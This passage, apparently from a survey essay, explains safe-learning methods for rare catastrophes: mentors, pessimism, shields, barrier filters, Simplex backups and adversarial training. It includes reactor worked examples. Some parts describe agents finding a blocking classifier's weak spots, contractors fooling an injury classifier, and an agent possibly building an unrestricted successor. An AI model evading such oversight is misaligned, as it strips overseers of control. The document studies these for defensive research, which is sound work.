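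The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to settings where actions affect what happens later and the learner must also earn reward. They describe it as possibly the first formal proof that a learner can do well and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets. The designer fixes the length of the run in advance and makes the learner stricter for longer runs. If each input is a single number, the learner accepts an answer from an input up to 0.1 units away in a run of 100 rounds, but only up to 0.001 units away in a run of a million.

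The bound on the number of questions depends heavily on n, how many numbers it takes to describe an input. Over T rounds, it grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million rounds is a question in about 3% of rounds when n is 1, 53% when n is 10 and 93% when n is 100. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from an existing set of data could reduce the questions considerably.

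The learner also needs a measure of distance that already reflects the danger. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, if the risk of cancer jumped for X-ray spots above 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart despite their similar size. For T2's mixture, the measure would have to place 385°F and 395°F far apart, and nobody could have designed it that way without knowing about the second reaction. Plaut and colleagues compare requiring such a measure to requiring a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

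The guarantees are also relative to the mentor, so they provide little assurance if the mentor is unsafe. T2's operator, for example, asked for help, but the owners probably didn't know about the second reaction either.

Trinh and Plaut (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested asking for help in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that has learned to run right scores as well as one that has learned to find the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2026 paper, calls this goal-environment ambiguity. The two-worlds argument applies here to the learner itself, since the training record is the same whichever goal the agent has learned.

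When Trinh and Plaut changed the conditions, asking for help consistently improved the results. However, methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask did so only after the agent had made mistakes. Help that comes this late can still be useful in a game, but not after a catastrophe. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, so a coin in a new place would not have registered as unfamiliar.

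### Learning from careful people

People's behaviour can reveal dangers they have never seen happen. Inverse reinforcement learning uses this by inferring the rewards people seem to be pursuing from what they do. But many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A driver who never mounts the pavement might be trying to avoid scratching a wheel or killing a pedestrian, and the route alone isn't enough to tell which.

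People become much more careful when a catastrophe is possible. A driver may slow down near a school, leave extra space and look twice. Researchers have added signals of carefulness to inverse reinforcement learning and found that the learner could then tell catastrophic outcomes from merely undesirable ones. This works without any catastrophes in the data because the demonstrators have already learned about the danger elsewhere.

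Experts' choices can also show where a boundary lies. Suppose delivery drivers always take a 12-minute route when an 8-minute one exists. If the learner knows that the drivers want to be quick, it can infer that something on the faster route is forbidden. One such example doesn't show which part of the route is the problem, but further journeys that use some of the same roads can narrow it down.

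A learner can also build a safe set from the demonstrations. If operators have safely run a process at 340°F with 10% catalyst and at 360°F with 6%, the learner might count every setting on the straight line between those two as safe, such as 350°F with 8%. This is valid if the true safe set is convex, meaning that a straight line between two safe settings never leaves it. A dangerous combination in the middle would break that assumption, and neither demonstration would reveal the danger.

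All these methods learn what people believe to be dangerous, which may not be what is dangerous. Someone who doesn't know about a hazard shows no extra care near it, and someone with a mistaken fear will teach the learner to avoid something harmless. A learner can also mistake another motive for caution. T2's chemist stayed below 380°F while looking for a good yield, and a learner that took this for caution would have drawn roughly the right boundary by luck.

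### Staying near the data

A learner with no information about the danger can still avoid anything unfamiliar. One-class detection, which needs no examples of failure, fits a boundary around ordinary examples and flags whatever falls outside as unfamiliar.

Good batches at the Givaudan plant in Louisville ran at about 12 psig. A detector fitted to them might have given useful warning by flagging the 34 psig that the reactor reached about six minutes before it reached its safe limit. This would not have required anyone to know about the runaway reaction, although the operators would still have needed instructions on how to respond.

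Most unfamiliar conditions are harmless, so a detector that flags them all will raise false alarms. Ordinary inputs also vary, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them would stop 10,000 of every million ordinary requests. Loosening the detector's boundary reduces these false alarms but accepts more conditions unlike those in the training data. The detector also can't distinguish between two situations that produce the same sensor readings, even if a closed valve makes one of them deadly.

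Liaw and Plaut designed an algorithm that balances caution against usefulness without a mentor. It draws a trusted region around the familiar inputs, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 14 units for a million rounds. The learner always abstains outside this region. It divides the inputs within the region into small cells and acts in each cell until the results show that acting there does harm.

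The learner can therefore make mistakes inside the region but survive them, because the score falls by only a limited amount per unit of distance. Liaw and Plaut proved that if the inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution, the average loss per round approaches zero. When many inputs lie far from the familiar ones, the learner must abstain often and the loss falls slowly. The proof also depends on the same kind of slope limit as SafeOpt, so it would not hold if there were an abrupt second reaction inside the trusted region.

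Pessimism applies a similar idea to choosing actions. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed record without trying any actions itself. An ordinary algorithm tends to favour untried actions that it has overrated, because nothing in the record corrects the error. A pessimistic algorithm subtracts a penalty from its estimates, and the penalty is larger where data are scarce.

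Suppose a familiar action has an estimated value of 8 with an uncertainty of 1, and a rarely tried action has an estimated value of 10 with an uncertainty of 6. Subtracting the uncertainty as a penalty leaves 7 and 4, so the learner picks the familiar action. If the rarely tried action is better, the learner will never find out. And if a model is confident about inputs it has never seen, as the speech recognisers described earlier often were, the penalty will be too small for those inputs.

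*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines pessimism with help from mentors. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a terrible reward of −M is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it expects them to continue as long as nothing changes. When something new happens, it can no longer rule out −M, so its estimate of future reward drops. If the estimate falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

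Suppose the agent assigns probability p to receiving a reward of −M at every future step. Its estimate of future reward is then at most (1 − p) − pM, or 1 − (M + 1)p. This bound falls to −1, low enough for a mentor to take over, when p reaches 2/(M + 1), which is 0.2% if M is 999. Mentors also take over at random, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000, so that the agent can learn from them.

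Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. They also proved that it never causes an event E before a mentor does, provided that

M ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise E, and C is a constant. The designers don't need to know what E is, so the result covers catastrophes that nobody has conceived of, as long as the mentors never cause them and they are simple enough to describe.

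The required M doubles with each extra bit needed to describe an event, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an M of at least 10³⁰. The proved limit on how often mentors must step in for safety grows in proportion to M, so for such an event the theory does not show that the agent would work alone within any practical time.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other obstacles. No computer can run the agent exactly, because the agent considers every computable model of the world. It avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may be unable to achieve anything that requires going beyond its mentors. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

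### Methods that need some failures

Several well-known safety methods learn from failures, so they work only where failures are affordable or where a person can block them.

Lipton and colleagues proposed one such method, intrinsic fear, in 2016. It trains a second model on the situations that came shortly before past catastrophes, and uses its predictions to penalise the learner for getting close to another. This helps because a learner that has stopped failing can forget which actions to avoid and start failing again. But the second model cannot be trained until some catastrophes have happened.

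In 2020, Bharadhwaj and colleagues introduced conservative safety critics, which are trained to overestimate the chance that an action will lead to failure. The learner rejects actions whose estimate is above a threshold. This greatly reduced failures during training in simulated robot tasks, but the critic still learned from the failures that remained.

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, aim only to prevent agents from repeating catastrophic actions. Their algorithm stores each such action, and the situation in which it occurred, in a table that a group of agents can share. Once one agent has made a mistake, none of the others can repeat it in the same situation. In a simple test environment, these agents caused fewer catastrophes and earned more reward than agents using standard methods.

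Every entry in the table still requires one catastrophe, and it can be hard to tell which action to enter, because the action that made a disaster unavoidable may come long before the disaster is visible. At T2, that action may have been starting the batch without backup cooling, well before the temperature rose. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent is told which action it was, perhaps by investigators or from running a simulation backwards.

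Human intervention can prevent even the learner's first catastrophe. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play Atari video games for about four hours and block any action that would have been catastrophic. They then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking. This prevented all the catastrophes when they were simple, but only reduced them when they were more complex, because the agent found situations in which the classifier failed.

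The overseer's time also becomes a problem when dangerous attempts are rare. If one in every 100,000 actions is a dangerous attempt and the classifier needs 1,000 examples, the overseer has to watch about 100 million actions. At one action a second, that would take more than three years without a break. The overseer must also recognise every catastrophic action, whereas Ebtekar and Cohen's mentors only need to know a safe one.

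Designers can also let a learner fail where failure does no harm. *Online Learning 2*, an essay describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, considers a learner that is allowed to choose catastrophic actions during training because they are simulated or people only judge them on paper. If catastrophes are very rare, sampling ordinary situations would take far too many trials, so the learner samples from a guess about which situations are risky. The number of trials then depends on how good the guess is instead of how rare catastrophes are. The guess must give some weight to every truly risky situation, so for T2 it would have had to include temperatures above 390°F.

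## How are known limits built into a learning controller?

When engineers have calculated a temperature limit from a heat balance and small tests, a learning controller doesn't have to discover it. Its designers can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the temperature crosses the limit. Or they can add a filter that checks each action before it reaches the plant and blocks or changes the unsafe ones.

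### Why a penalty is weaker

A penalty still allows a controller to accept danger in exchange for reward. Suppose that running a batch hotter gains 1 unit of reward and an explosion loses 1,000. A controller that maximises average reward will run hotter whenever doing so adds less than one in 1,000 to the chance of an explosion. At three batches a week, an added risk just below that would mean an explosion about every six years.

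A larger penalty lowers the risk that is worth taking, but the controller still has to learn which actions carry the risk. If it trains on 10,000 simulated batches, it will probably never encounter an event that happens once in a million batches. Training also only approximates the best policy, so the controller may cross a limit even where the penalty outweighs the gain.

Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, trained 288 controllers this way, with a high penalty for breaking limits, to run a simulated polymerisation reactor, where small molecules join into long chains and give off a lot of heat. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches, and only two of those broke limits in fewer than 5% of recorded states. The better one still broke them in 1.54% of states and was slower than a fixed recipe tuned by hand.

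A filter does not use the reward, so it enforces the limits however much reward an action would bring. It also works from an untrained controller's first action. However, it needs a model of the plant to predict what each action will do.

### Shields

A shield is a filter that enforces a formal rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the rules in temporal logic, a precise language for statements about time, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The designers also supply a coarse model that allows for everything the plant might do. A program then works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the plant could be forced into one.

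Suppose a mixture must not exceed 190°C. Each minute of feeding can warm it by up to 10°C, and the reactant left in the vessel can warm it by another 10°C in the minute after the feed stops. The program first rules out every temperature above 190°C, then rules out 190°C with reactant still in the vessel, because the mixture could reach 200°C a minute later. Feeding at 180°C could lead to that state, so the shield blocks it, but feeding at 170°C is allowed.

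The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen. Either way, it doesn't depend on how the learner works. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields that treat the policy as a black box and intervene only when the system would otherwise break the rule. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a stricter kind, which allows only actions that are provably safe in a formal model. In both cases, the proof covers only what the model includes.

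### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor tracks the plant and switches control to the simple one before the plant reaches an unrecoverable state.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case of this kind of protection where the complex controller was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

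Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, however complicated the main controller becomes. They don't have to repeat the verification when the main controller changes, which is useful if it keeps learning. Hobbs and colleagues add that people should still have some confidence in the main controller.

In a reactor, the backup might stop the feed and turn the cooling on fully. The monitor must act while those steps can still work. In the earlier batch example, a cooling failure became dangerous once more than a third of the reactant was unreacted. The monitor would have to stop the feed before then, even though the thermometer would show a normal 80°C.

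### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function tightens the controller's limits gradually, so the plant need not switch abruptly to a backup. It is a quantity h, calculated from the state of the plant, that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a temperature limit, the simplest choice is the number of degrees left:

h = Tmax − T

The filter allows only actions that satisfy

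dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the designers choose. The margin may therefore shrink by no more than a fixed fraction of itself per minute. Because Tmax is constant, dh/dt equals −dT/dt, and the condition becomes

dT/dt ≤ α(Tmax − T)

With Tmax = 190°C and α = 0.1 per minute, the limits are as follows.

| Temperature | Fastest heating allowed |
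|---|---|
| 150°C | 4°C a minute |
| 170°C | 2°C a minute |
| 180°C | 1°C a minute |
| 190°C | None |
| 195°C | Must cool by at least 0.5°C a minute |

If the controller always heats as fast as the filter allows, the margin after t minutes is its starting value times e^(−αt). A mixture that starts at 150°C reaches 175.3°C after ten minutes and 188.0°C after 30, but never reaches 190°C.

The filter changes the controller's choice as little as possible. At 180°C it would leave a request to heat by 0.5°C a minute unchanged and reduce a request for 3°C a minute to 1°C. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form of this calculation, which finds the action closest to the request among those that satisfy the condition. If such an action always exists, a plant that starts in the safe set stays there.

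A larger α allows faster heating near the limit. With α = 1, the controller could heat the mixture by 10°C a minute at 180°C, but the cooling would then have to slow the temperature rise much more sharply in the last few degrees.

### Why staying below the limit is not enough

With h = Tmax − T, there may be no action that satisfies the condition. For the mixture in the earlier heat balance, coolant at 70°C and a cooling coefficient k of 2.1 at full strength put the point of no return at 83.5°C. Suppose the designers overlook this and set Tmax to 130°C, where the decomposition becomes dangerous, and α to 0.1.

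At 100°C the mixture generates 148 watts of heat per kilogram and the cooling removes 63. With a heat capacity of 2 kJ/(kg·K), the mixture warms by about 2.5°C a minute. The filter allows 3°C a minute, so it doesn't intervene. The warming first exceeds that limit at about 101°C, which is more than 17 degrees above the temperature at which the cooling became too weak to stop it.

The safe set must therefore contain only states from which the available cooling can still hold the temperature. In this example the set ends at 83.5°C, so h = 83.5 − T would work as long as the cooling kept its full strength. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall, which hasn't yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

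In *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors*, Zhou and Matias (2026) apply the same idea to the feed. For each feed rate, they calculate how much heat the plant would have to remove to hold its temperature, and they allow that rate only if the plant can remove that much.

In *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023), Bo, Agyeman and colleagues calculated the whole safe set for a simulated reactor. The reactor had to stay between about 72 and 82°C, and the controller could change only the coolant's temperature. The safe set excluded some states within those limits because the concentration of reactant was already too high or too low for any coolant temperature to keep the reactor in range. The researchers then compared controllers over 10,000 test runs each.

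| What the controller was rewarded for | Check on each action | Runs that left the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within the physical limits | No | 34.3% |
| The same, with five times the training | No | 14.6% |
| Staying within the safe set | No | 8.4% |
| The same, with five times the training | No | 4.8% |
| Staying within the safe set | Yes | None |

Giving the controller information about the safe set helped more than giving it five times as much training, but only checking each action eliminated the failures. When the check rejected an action, the system immediately retrained the controller and had it generate another. This retraining also cut the controller's failure rate without the check from 7.91% to 0.02%.

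The proof that the reactor stays safe assumes unlimited retries. In the version with random disturbances, the computer had time for only about two rounds of retraining in each six-second step, so a real plant would need a safe fallback action in case the retries ran out.

A barrier filter can also be left with no valid action when its safety condition requires more than the equipment can do. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides tests that designers of linear systems can run in advance to find such conflicts. Even when a filter keeps a plant safe, it can stop the plant doing its job. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses systems that come to rest in the wrong place or circle indefinitely because of the filter.

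### Physical laws in the learned model

A filter's model has to be right in conditions for which there are no data. Designers can improve its chances by fixing part of the model from known physics and letting the algorithm learn the rest. For a cooled reactor they might fix the energy balance

c × dT/dt = q(T) − k(T − T_c)

and learn only q, the heat the reaction makes at each temperature.

Records of safe operation can then reveal a danger. Suppose the reactor from the heat balance, with coolant at 70°C, has run steadily at 73.47°C with k = 3.0 and at 74.72°C with k = 2.5. At a steady temperature, the reaction makes as much heat as the cooling removes, so q was 3.0 × 3.47 = 10.4 watts per kilogram at 73.47°C and 2.5 × 4.72 = 11.8 watts per kilogram at 74.72°C.

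If q rises exponentially, θ is 1.25/ln(11.8/10.4), or about 10 K, and the balance predicts a runaway once k falls below about 2.0. A straight line through the same two temperatures did not predict this. An error of 0.1°C in the first reading would put the predicted threshold anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.1, so the designers would need a safety margin.

The extra information comes from the exponential law, which chemists established from other reactions. It describes only the reaction in the data. If a second reaction started at 90°C, it would contribute almost nothing to q at 74°C, so the model would miss that reaction even if it conserved energy perfectly.

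Some designers let a neural network predict the temperature directly and penalise it during training for violating the physical equation. This is a weaker constraint than building the equation into the model, because the network may still violate the equation in conditions where the penalty was not applied.

Companies have used combined models of this kind for some time. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, mention polymer plants that add neural networks to mass and energy balances. These models serve as virtual sensors, estimating quantities that no instrument measures directly.

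### Learned controllers against ordinary ones

The two main alternatives to a learned controller are PID control and model predictive control. A PID controller adjusts a valve according to how far a reading is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. Many plants use a PI controller, which ignores how fast the reading is changing. A model predictive controller repeatedly simulates the next few minutes and chooses the inputs that give the best result within the limits.

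How well a learned controller appears to perform depends heavily on which controller it is compared with. *Real-time nonlinear model predictive control framework for event-triggered switching* (2026) compares predictive control with PID control on a simulated polymerisation reactor. Predictive control took 3.81 to 3.89 hours a batch and PID control took 4.07 to 5.56. Predictive control satisfied its constraints 90% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the scenario, while PID control satisfied them 72% of the time under normal conditions and 16.5% in the worst case. A learned controller can therefore beat a PID controller and still be worse than the predictive controller a well-equipped plant already has.

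Brandner and Lucia's best controllers worked within an expert's recipe. The learner chose 14 numbers, such as feed rates and target temperatures, and left the rest of the control to simple controllers. The resulting controllers broke no limits in 50 test batches and finished more than an hour faster than the fixed recipe. A predictive controller with an exact model was faster still. With only 50 batches tested, the chance of a violation could still be as high as about 6% per batch, by the rule of three.

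Predictive controllers need a model, which is often too expensive to build for a product made in small quantities. In *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026) learned one from a single two-hour run of a simulated reactor under a PI controller. Their controller had to keep the mixture within 2°C of 90°C. It also had to ensure that the mixture would stay below 109°C if all cooling failed, a limit that takes account of the unreacted material.

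When the aim was to maximise polymer production, a controller that relied on the model's best guess broke both limits severely in its first batch. It kept breaking them in later batches, even though its data then included the earlier violations. A version that required 95% confidence of staying within the limits broke neither limit in the first batch of any of 20 simulations. It made much less polymer at first, but by about the seventh batch it was making nearly as much as a controller that had the true model.

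The controller greatly reduced risk by accepting a temporary loss of output, but 95% confidence would be far too low for preventing a catastrophe. The simulated reactor also changed smoothly and had a measurement for each of its ten state variables, which few real reactors have.

Durkin and colleagues trained their controller by offline reinforcement learning on records of 100 simulated runs of each task. In those runs, PI controllers with random settings operated a reactor that would run away at about 92°C. On a scale where the worst recorded run scored 0 and the best 100, the average recorded run scored 44.5 and the learned controller scored 92. However, randomly tuned controllers are a weak standard, and the score measures control quality rather than how often the reactor exceeded a limit.

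They also added a second network that estimated the cost of each action and nudged the controller towards lower-cost ones. This raised the learned controller's worst score during start-up from 72.7 to 81.1. This correction gives no guarantee, because the cost estimate is learned. A conventional network estimated costs more accurately than the one they chose, but its corrections were less reliable, and for the coolant temperature they often pointed in the opposite direction.

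The benefit of a filter is clearest under unfamiliar conditions. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) trains a network to imitate a predictive controller for a nuclear reactor, because the network can calculate actions faster. In tests on unfamiliar power demands so extreme that even the predictive controller exceeded the limits, the network alone exceeded them by 10 to 24 times as much. With a safety layer filtering its actions, the network did no worse than the predictive controller.

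Zhou and Matias linked conventional controllers, which do not learn, so that the plant cut the feed when temperature control required more cooling than the plant could supply. In simulation, the batch times were comparable to those of a predictive controller that adapted its model. A company that knows its cooling limit may therefore gain little from a learned controller.

### When the model or the sensor is wrong

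A filter's guarantee applies to the model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it fails if the real plant differs from the model too much. Designers can allow for errors of a known size. Suppose that heat missing from the model can add up to d degrees a minute. The filter then ensures only that

dT/dt ≤ α(Tmax − T) + d

so the temperature can rise to Tmax + d/α. With d = 0.5 and α = 0.1, that is 5°C above the limit. To keep the mixture below 190°C, the designers would have to set Tmax at 185°C and give up five degrees of operating range. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed plant stays within an enlarged version of the safe set.

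Bo and colleagues tested the value of such a margin by adding random changes to the concentration and temperature of the incoming material. A check that considered the worst possible disturbance prevented every failure in 10,000 runs. A check that ignored the disturbances let 28 runs fail. The guarantee covered only changes of up to 0.1 moles per litre in concentration and 2 K in temperature.

A controller can also estimate the model's error as it runs. If the model predicts heating of 1°C a minute and the thermometer shows 1.4°C, the filter can subtract the extra 0.4°C from what it allows next. Several methods listed in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) combine reinforcement learning with this kind of estimate. This estimate suits gradual changes, such as scale building up in a cooling jacket, but would be too slow for an abrupt change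 such as T2's second reaction.

This remedy can be dangerous if a sensor fails. If the thermometer sticks at 150°C, the filter in the worked example keeps allowing a rise of 4°C a minute, and the mixture passes 190°C after ten minutes. An estimator would make this worse, because it would treat the difference between the expected rise and the unchanging reading as cooling, and the filter would then allow 8°C a minute. The filter therefore needs its own thermometer and a rule that hands control to a backup when the two thermometers disagree or the estimated error is implausibly large.

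A wider margin doesn't help if the model omits the variable that matters. The limits at the Givaudan plant, for example, didn't include the state of the vent. A backup that responded to unusual pressure, whatever its cause, might have helped there. But a backup also depends on what its designers foresaw. At T2, the obvious backup was more cooling, but the cooling had failed.

Dietterich (2025) argues in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that engineered systems are robust to known hazards but vulnerable to new ones, and that no detector is guaranteed to catch everything new. A backup that starts only when a detector triggers it will therefore not start if the detector misses a new hazard.

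Some limits can't be written as a formula. No instrument measures whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, for example. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained classifier instead, and estimates its error rate from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Users can then require, for instance, that fewer than 1% of answers be harmful. At similar performance, the results were up to 140 times safer than those of earlier methods in one set of experiments, but only up to three times safer in another. The guarantee requires labelled examples of the harm, and there are no real examples of a catastrophe to label.

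## Can invented catastrophes replace the missing ones in training?

Developers who have no examples of a catastrophe can make some up. People can recognise a description of a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian at 65 miles an hour as a catastrophe without seeing it happen, so they can label such descriptions for a learner to train on. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked out what this kind of training would have to achieve.

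### Judging events that never happened

In Christiano's model, an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. During training, the developers can show any transcript to an oracle, which judges whether it is catastrophic. The transcript can be made up, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the real world. Once the agent is in use, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as complete failure.

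The oracle supplies the information about catastrophes that safe records lack. T2's laboratory records contained no batch at 400°F, but an oracle who understood the chemistry would have rejected a transcript of one. The method therefore depends on what the oracle knows; T2's own chemist, for example, would probably have approved the batch.

Training works as follows:

1. Search every possible environment, running the agent in each one.
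2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again.
3. When the search finds nothing, let the agent act in a real episode.

This process must end if the agent is a competent learner, because the agent can learn from each catastrophe the search finds. Suppose the agent has 1,000 candidate policies and at least one of them is never catastrophic. Every catastrophic transcript rules out at least the policy that produced it, so the search can find at most 999 catastrophes. If every decision is yes or no, the agent can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Each mistake then rules out at least half of them, so the search can find at most nine catastrophes.

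The difficulty is searching for catastrophes to train on. If the agent can observe any of ten things at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years, and each further step would multiply that time by ten.

Christiano suggested replacing the full search with an adversary, a second learner that plays the part of the environment. The adversary scores +1 when it produces a catastrophic transcript and −1 when it doesn't, so it learns to find the agent's weaknesses. Every catastrophe it finds goes into the agent's training data, and a real episode begins only after the adversary has failed many times in a row. This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that a model handles badly and train the model on them.

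If the adversary fails 1,000 times in a row, the rule of three puts its success rate below about 0.3%. But this estimate applies only to situations this adversary produces, and the real environment may produce others. Christiano saw serious problems with adversarial training and did not expect it to be enough by itself.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, hopes to avoid the search. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to estimate the chance of catastrophe from the numbers inside a model and then train the model to lower the estimate. This would require no catastrophic examples. However, one of the group's main results so far concerns simple networks with random weights, which are very different from language models.

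### What counts as the agent's fault

Christiano assumed that some policy is never catastrophic, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that this is a strong assumption. Suppose the environment can do anything that a computer could calculate, and the oracle looks only at outcomes. Then for every outcome the oracle would call catastrophic, some environment brings it about regardless of what the agent does, so no policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. For example, a reactor controller can't prevent an explosion if an aircraft crashes into the reactor.

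Shah concluded that either the developers must limit what the environment can do, or the oracle must take the agent's actions into account. Christiano's definition already leans towards the second option, because a transcript is catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in circumstances it should have been able to handle. Under this definition, the aircraft doesn't count against the controller.

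But an oracle that judges actions will probably judge them by whether the agent could have known they would cause harm. The agent would then learn not to cause a catastrophe knowingly, which is a weaker goal than never letting one happen. The oracle might excuse a controller that heated T2's mixture to 400°F, since nothing in the batch records indicated that this was dangerous.

### Labelling imagined behaviour

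Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) tested a method of this kind, ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. The algorithm first learns from recorded behaviour how the environment responds to actions. It uses this knowledge to generate hypothetical behaviour, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model then learns to predict the labels. The agent starts to act only after this training, and it chooses actions that the reward model rates highly.

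The algorithm chooses what to show the user by looking for the trajectory τ, a sequence of situations and actions, that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how informative the user's answer is likely to be, p is the trajectory's probability under the learned model of the environment, and λ sets how much realism matters. The four versions of J favour behaviour for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain, behaviour it scores highly, behaviour it scores poorly, and behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled.

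Suppose a video of a car drifting onto the verge has J = 5 and log p = −2, while a video of a car appearing in the middle of a field has J = 9 and log p = −8. With λ = 1, the totals J + λ log p are 3 and 1, so the user sees the drifting car. With λ = 0.1, they are 4.8 and 8.2, so the user sees the video of the car in the field, which is more informative but shows something that may never happen.

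In one experiment, an agent had to cross a flat map to a goal without entering a trap. During training it started far from the trap, and in the test it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. The reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state although the agent had visited none of them, and the agent never entered the trap. When the questions used for training covered only situations the agent had been in, the reward model learned nothing about the trap, and the agent ended up in it 75% of the time.

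The experiment's conditions were favourable. A program that knew the true rewards took the place of a human user, the researchers wrote the rule for movement by hand instead of having the algorithm learn it, and the algorithm could ask about any point on the map. In a car-racing game, where the algorithm had to learn the environment from images, realistic questions worked best because the unrealistic ones were hard to interpret. Performance in the game fell most when the researchers left out the behaviour that the reward model rated badly, because unsafe situations rarely came up otherwise.

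Judging a hypothetical batch requires predicting what would happen and deciding whether that would be bad. In ReQueST, a learned model predicts the outcome and the user judges only whether it is bad. A model trained on T2's 110 laboratory batches would probably have predicted that a batch at 400°F simply finished sooner, and a user who saw that prediction would have labelled it good.

According to DeepMind's summary of the work, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), the method had succeeded only in simulations with fairly simple dynamics. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues then tried it with real people and a three-dimensional simulated world in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). In this world, an agent collected apples on a platform without walls. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the platform, and the algorithm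 learned from recordings of their exploration how the world looked and responded. People spent another ten hours drawing curves to show how good each moment of a generated video was, with negative values near the platform's edge.

The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced these falls by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining falls were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When the researchers retrained the agent without any recordings that contained an unsafe state, it was about as safe as before.

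This is good evidence that a learner can avoid a danger that never appears in its recordings, but people could see this danger coming. An agent gets close to an edge before it falls, so the contractors could mark the approach as bad. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where almost nothing separates safe from unsafe. T2's second reaction was more like the cup, since nothing looked wrong at 380°F.

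### Attacking a story filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on language in a project that Christiano had proposed. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, had one model continue short stories and treated a new sentence in which a character got hurt as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, rejected any proposed sentence that seemed to contain an injury.

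Contractors then wrote passages containing injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers added these to its training data. Another language model paraphrased the successful attacks to produce more. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. At those rates, contractors using the tool for 1,000 hours would still find about 2,300 failures, down from 4,600.

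The remaining failures also seemed milder. The original classifier had accepted a line implying that a character had lost his only hand. One of the worst lines that got past the final classifier implied only that a character's father had died earlier. However, this judgement came from one researcher who read ten examples for each classifier. When members of the research team attacked the classifiers, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently.

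Ordinary testing would not have shown the improvement. About 100,000 passages that the researchers had not selected for difficulty contained 2,447 injuries, and the classifier missed two of them both before and after adversarial training. It missed so few partly because it was strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless passages. This did little harm to the stories, because the story model could propose another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be close to useless.

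### Classifiers trained on invented requests

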